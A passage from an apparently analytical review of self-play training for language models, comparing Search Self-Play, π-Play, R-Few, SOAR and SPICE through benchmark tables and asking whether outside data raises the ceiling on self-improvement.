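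| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 55.1 | 58.5 |

The first model's gain of 26.4 points mostly brought it level with its instruction-tuned version. ZeroSearch, Search-R1 and R-Search, which had already been trained as search agents, gained only about 2 points each. Much of the larger gains probably came from learning to use the search tool.

Freezing either role removed most of the gain. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score rose from 41.5 to 49.5 when both roles trained, but only to 44.2 when the proposer was frozen. The solver soon answered about 90% of the frozen proposer's questions correctly, and its scores on two held-out benchmarks rose and then fell. With the solver frozen, the average was 41.7, but scores rose from 44.2 to 52.4 on one set of simple questions and fell from 51.2 to 32.0 on a set of harder ones.

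The proposer starts from answers taken from public training sets, so people had already chosen which facts were worth asking about. Lu and colleagues nonetheless describe the method as working without supervision.

### Learning from the route to a question

A search-based proposer leaves a record of how it found its facts, which most systems throw away. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *π-Play*, use it to train the solver. A third role, the teacher, is a slowly updated copy of the solver that can read this record. As the solver writes an answer, the teacher computes how probable each token would be for someone who had seen the record. The solver earns a reward for a correct final answer and loses some for differing from the teacher:

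objective = correctness − *λ* × distance from the teacher's probabilities

This gives the solver feedback on every token instead of one verdict at the end. The weight *λ* shrinks over three rounds, so the solver relies on the teacher less and less.

In one example, the proposer reads about Luna 19, a Soviet spacecraft that orbited the Moon, and learns that its design came from the Ye-8 class. A search for that class leads to Luna 21, which put the rover Lunokhod 2 on the Moon. The proposer then asks which country operated Lunokhod 2, "deployed by the Ye-8 series spacecraft used in the Luna 19 mission". The proposer's recorded steps pass through two spacecraft, but the question names the rover, so the solver can answer it without following those steps.

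The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks. Dr. Zero is a similar self-play system without a teacher.

| Model | Untrained | Dr. Zero, rounds 1, 2, 3 | π-Play, rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.8 | 31.4, 34.6, 35.0 | 35.5, 35.7, 35.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 23.8 | 36.4, 37.6, 38.0 | 37.8, 38.8, 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3 | 32.3, 37.6, 39.3 | 36.4, 39.0, 40.0 |

The teacher mainly sped up progress on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, where its lead shrank from 4.1 points after the first round to less than 1 after the third. The lead lasted only on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where π-Play scored 37.9 without the teacher's guidance. It scored 37.7 when the teacher saw only the final answer, so the record itself mattered. The schedule for *λ* mattered too, since the best fixed value scored only 38.3.

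### Human questions as an anchor

R-Few adds human questions to R-Zero. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on R-Zero, sampled 1% (about 2,300) or 5% (about 11,600) of 232,000 question-answer pairs from the web. The proposer is given up to five of the sampled pairs each time it writes a question. The solver trains on a mixture of human and generated questions that it answers correctly 30% to 70% of the time.

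| Average over nine benchmarks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, all 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

The effect is clearer in the proposer's questions than in the scores. A measure of varied wording in R-Zero's questions fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps, then recovered only because the questions had become extremely long. R-Few's questions stayed about the same in length and variety. Yu and colleagues write that R-Few "delays the performance plateau" of R-Zero.

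It's unclear how much of the higher score comes from self-play, because the solver also trains directly on the human questions and the paper doesn't compare R-Few with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 2,300 or 11,600 questions. Generated questions still get their labels from majority votes, so the human questions keep the proposer on topic but don't make those labels reliable.

### Paying the proposer for progress

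A proposer can also receive outside information through its reward alone. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) collected competition problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Their system, SOAR, rewards the proposer when its questions help a solver with those problems. The proposer never sees the problems, whereas Bailey and colleagues show their proposer an unsolved target each time.

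In each step, the proposer writes four sets of 64 questions with answers. Four copies of the solver train on each set for ten updates and then attempt 64 of the hard problems. The set's reward is the average rise in their accuracy. If recent rewards have averaged more than one percentage point, a solver trained on the best set becomes the new starting point. Otherwise, all the copies are discarded. The starting point changed at most four times in 200 steps.

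Sundaram and colleagues then trained new solvers on the hard problems plus the questions behind these promotions. The table gives pass@32 on held-out hard problems from two collections, with standard deviations:

| Training | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 ± 1.3 | 6.4 |
| Hard problems only | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 |
| Hard problems only, four times as many attempts | 12.4 ± 7.4 | not reported |
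| With questions from a proposer rewarded for difficulty | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 |
| With SOAR's questions | 18.9 ± 5.3 | 12.3 ± 2.0 |
| With 128 human-made MATH questions | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 |
| With 6,750 human-made MATH questions | 22.0 ± 2.4 | 16.2 ± 0.4 |

SOAR's 128 to 256 questions helped the solver nearly as much as human-made ones, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only 33% of their answers correct. The proposer rewarded for difficulty wrote correct answers 55% of the time, but its questions were much less varied, and one of its three training runs produced questions that hardly helped. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that variety and clear questions matter more than correct answers when a solver is stuck. That may hold for getting started, but assuming it holds for long runs would be risky, because wrong labels have harmed other loops.

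One SOAR run took 32 processors for 48 to 60 hours, about 16 to 20 times the compute needed to train one solver on the hard problems. The run with four times as many attempts is therefore not an equal-compute comparison. The solvers still failed most of the time, with a pass@1 of 1.7% on the MATH problems.

### Does outside information remove the ceiling?

Liu, Jin and colleagues call their corpus a "near-inexhaustible external signal" and argue that sustained improvement requires one. The five systems give this claim uneven support:

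| System | What enters from outside | Length of training | Still improving at the end? | Closed version at equal compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 20,000 web documents | 640 steps | Yes, according to its authors | Same number of steps, but unclear what the closed version was |
| Search Self-Play | Wikipedia, and answers from training sets | 150–200 steps | Yes, according to its authors | No |
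| R-Few | 2,300 or 11,600 human questions with answers | 100 solver steps | Plateau came later than R-Zero's | R-Zero, without a matched budget |
| SOAR | 359 or 714 hard problems with answers | Up to 200 proposer steps | No, rewards had levelled off | Proposer rewarded for difficulty, without a matched budget |
| π-Play | Wikipedia | 3 rounds, 150 steps in all | Slightly, on two of three models | No |

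In principle, outside data raises the limit on what a model can learn about the world but doesn't abolish it. If *D* is everything that enters the loop, the earlier inequality becomes

*I*(*W*; *M*ₜ) ≤ *I*(*W*; *M*₀, *D*)

The model can now learn at most what the documents contain. In practice it will learn far less, because the only feedback on each attempt is whether it was right or wrong.

Suppose a closed loop's score peaks at 50 after 100 steps and then falls to 40. An open loop that stays at 50 is only more stable. An open loop that improves until step 300 and levels off at 55 has a later and higher plateau. To show that it also has a higher ceiling, researchers would need evidence that the closed loop could not reach 55 with better settings or a longer run.

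By this standard, there is good evidence that outside information makes the loop more stable. R-Few kept its questions from degenerating, and Search Self-Play's evidence check kept out many bad ones. R-Few also seems to have delayed the plateau. Nobody has shown that outside information raises the ceiling. SPICE comes closest, but its one comparison with a closed loop is hard to interpret. SOAR got past the point where direct training on hard problems levelled off, but both kinds of training used the same outside problems, so the gain came from the questions the model wrote for itself.

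π-Play gives the best evidence against the strong form of the claim. On Qwen3-4B it stopped improving after the first or second round, with most of Wikipedia still unread. The documents can't have run out, so something else must have set the limit, perhaps the questions, the size of the model or what the benchmarks could measure. Liang and colleagues' larger sets of software issues, which added little, pointed the same way. A loop that has stopped finding useful tasks in its material may gain little from more of the same material.

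### Whether an open loop is still self-improvement

Even a closed loop usually starts with something from people. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) describes a hypothetical closed system that contains a proof checker and a collection of theorems and conjectures. People supply the goals and the means of checking, but the system writes its own lemmas, proves them and uses them to reach harder theorems.

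SOAR is close to this, because it uses the hard problems only to check whether its questions worked. SPICE learns from documents that people wrote, but no person sets its exercises. I would call both self-improvement. R-Few is harder to classify, since its solver practises directly on thousands of human questions with answers, which is ordinary training with self-play added.

Wen's stricter test is whether gains make a system better at producing further gains. SPICE's proposer wrote harder questions as training went on. A solver frozen at step 200 correctly answered 55% of the questions written at that step but only 35% of those written at the end of training. However, harder questions aren't always more useful. SOAR measured usefulness directly and found that its trained proposer helped new solvers more reliably than an untrained one. But the trained proposer was no better than the base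 model at solving the hard problems, and the improved solver never took over as proposer, so the solver's gains could not improve the proposer's teaching.
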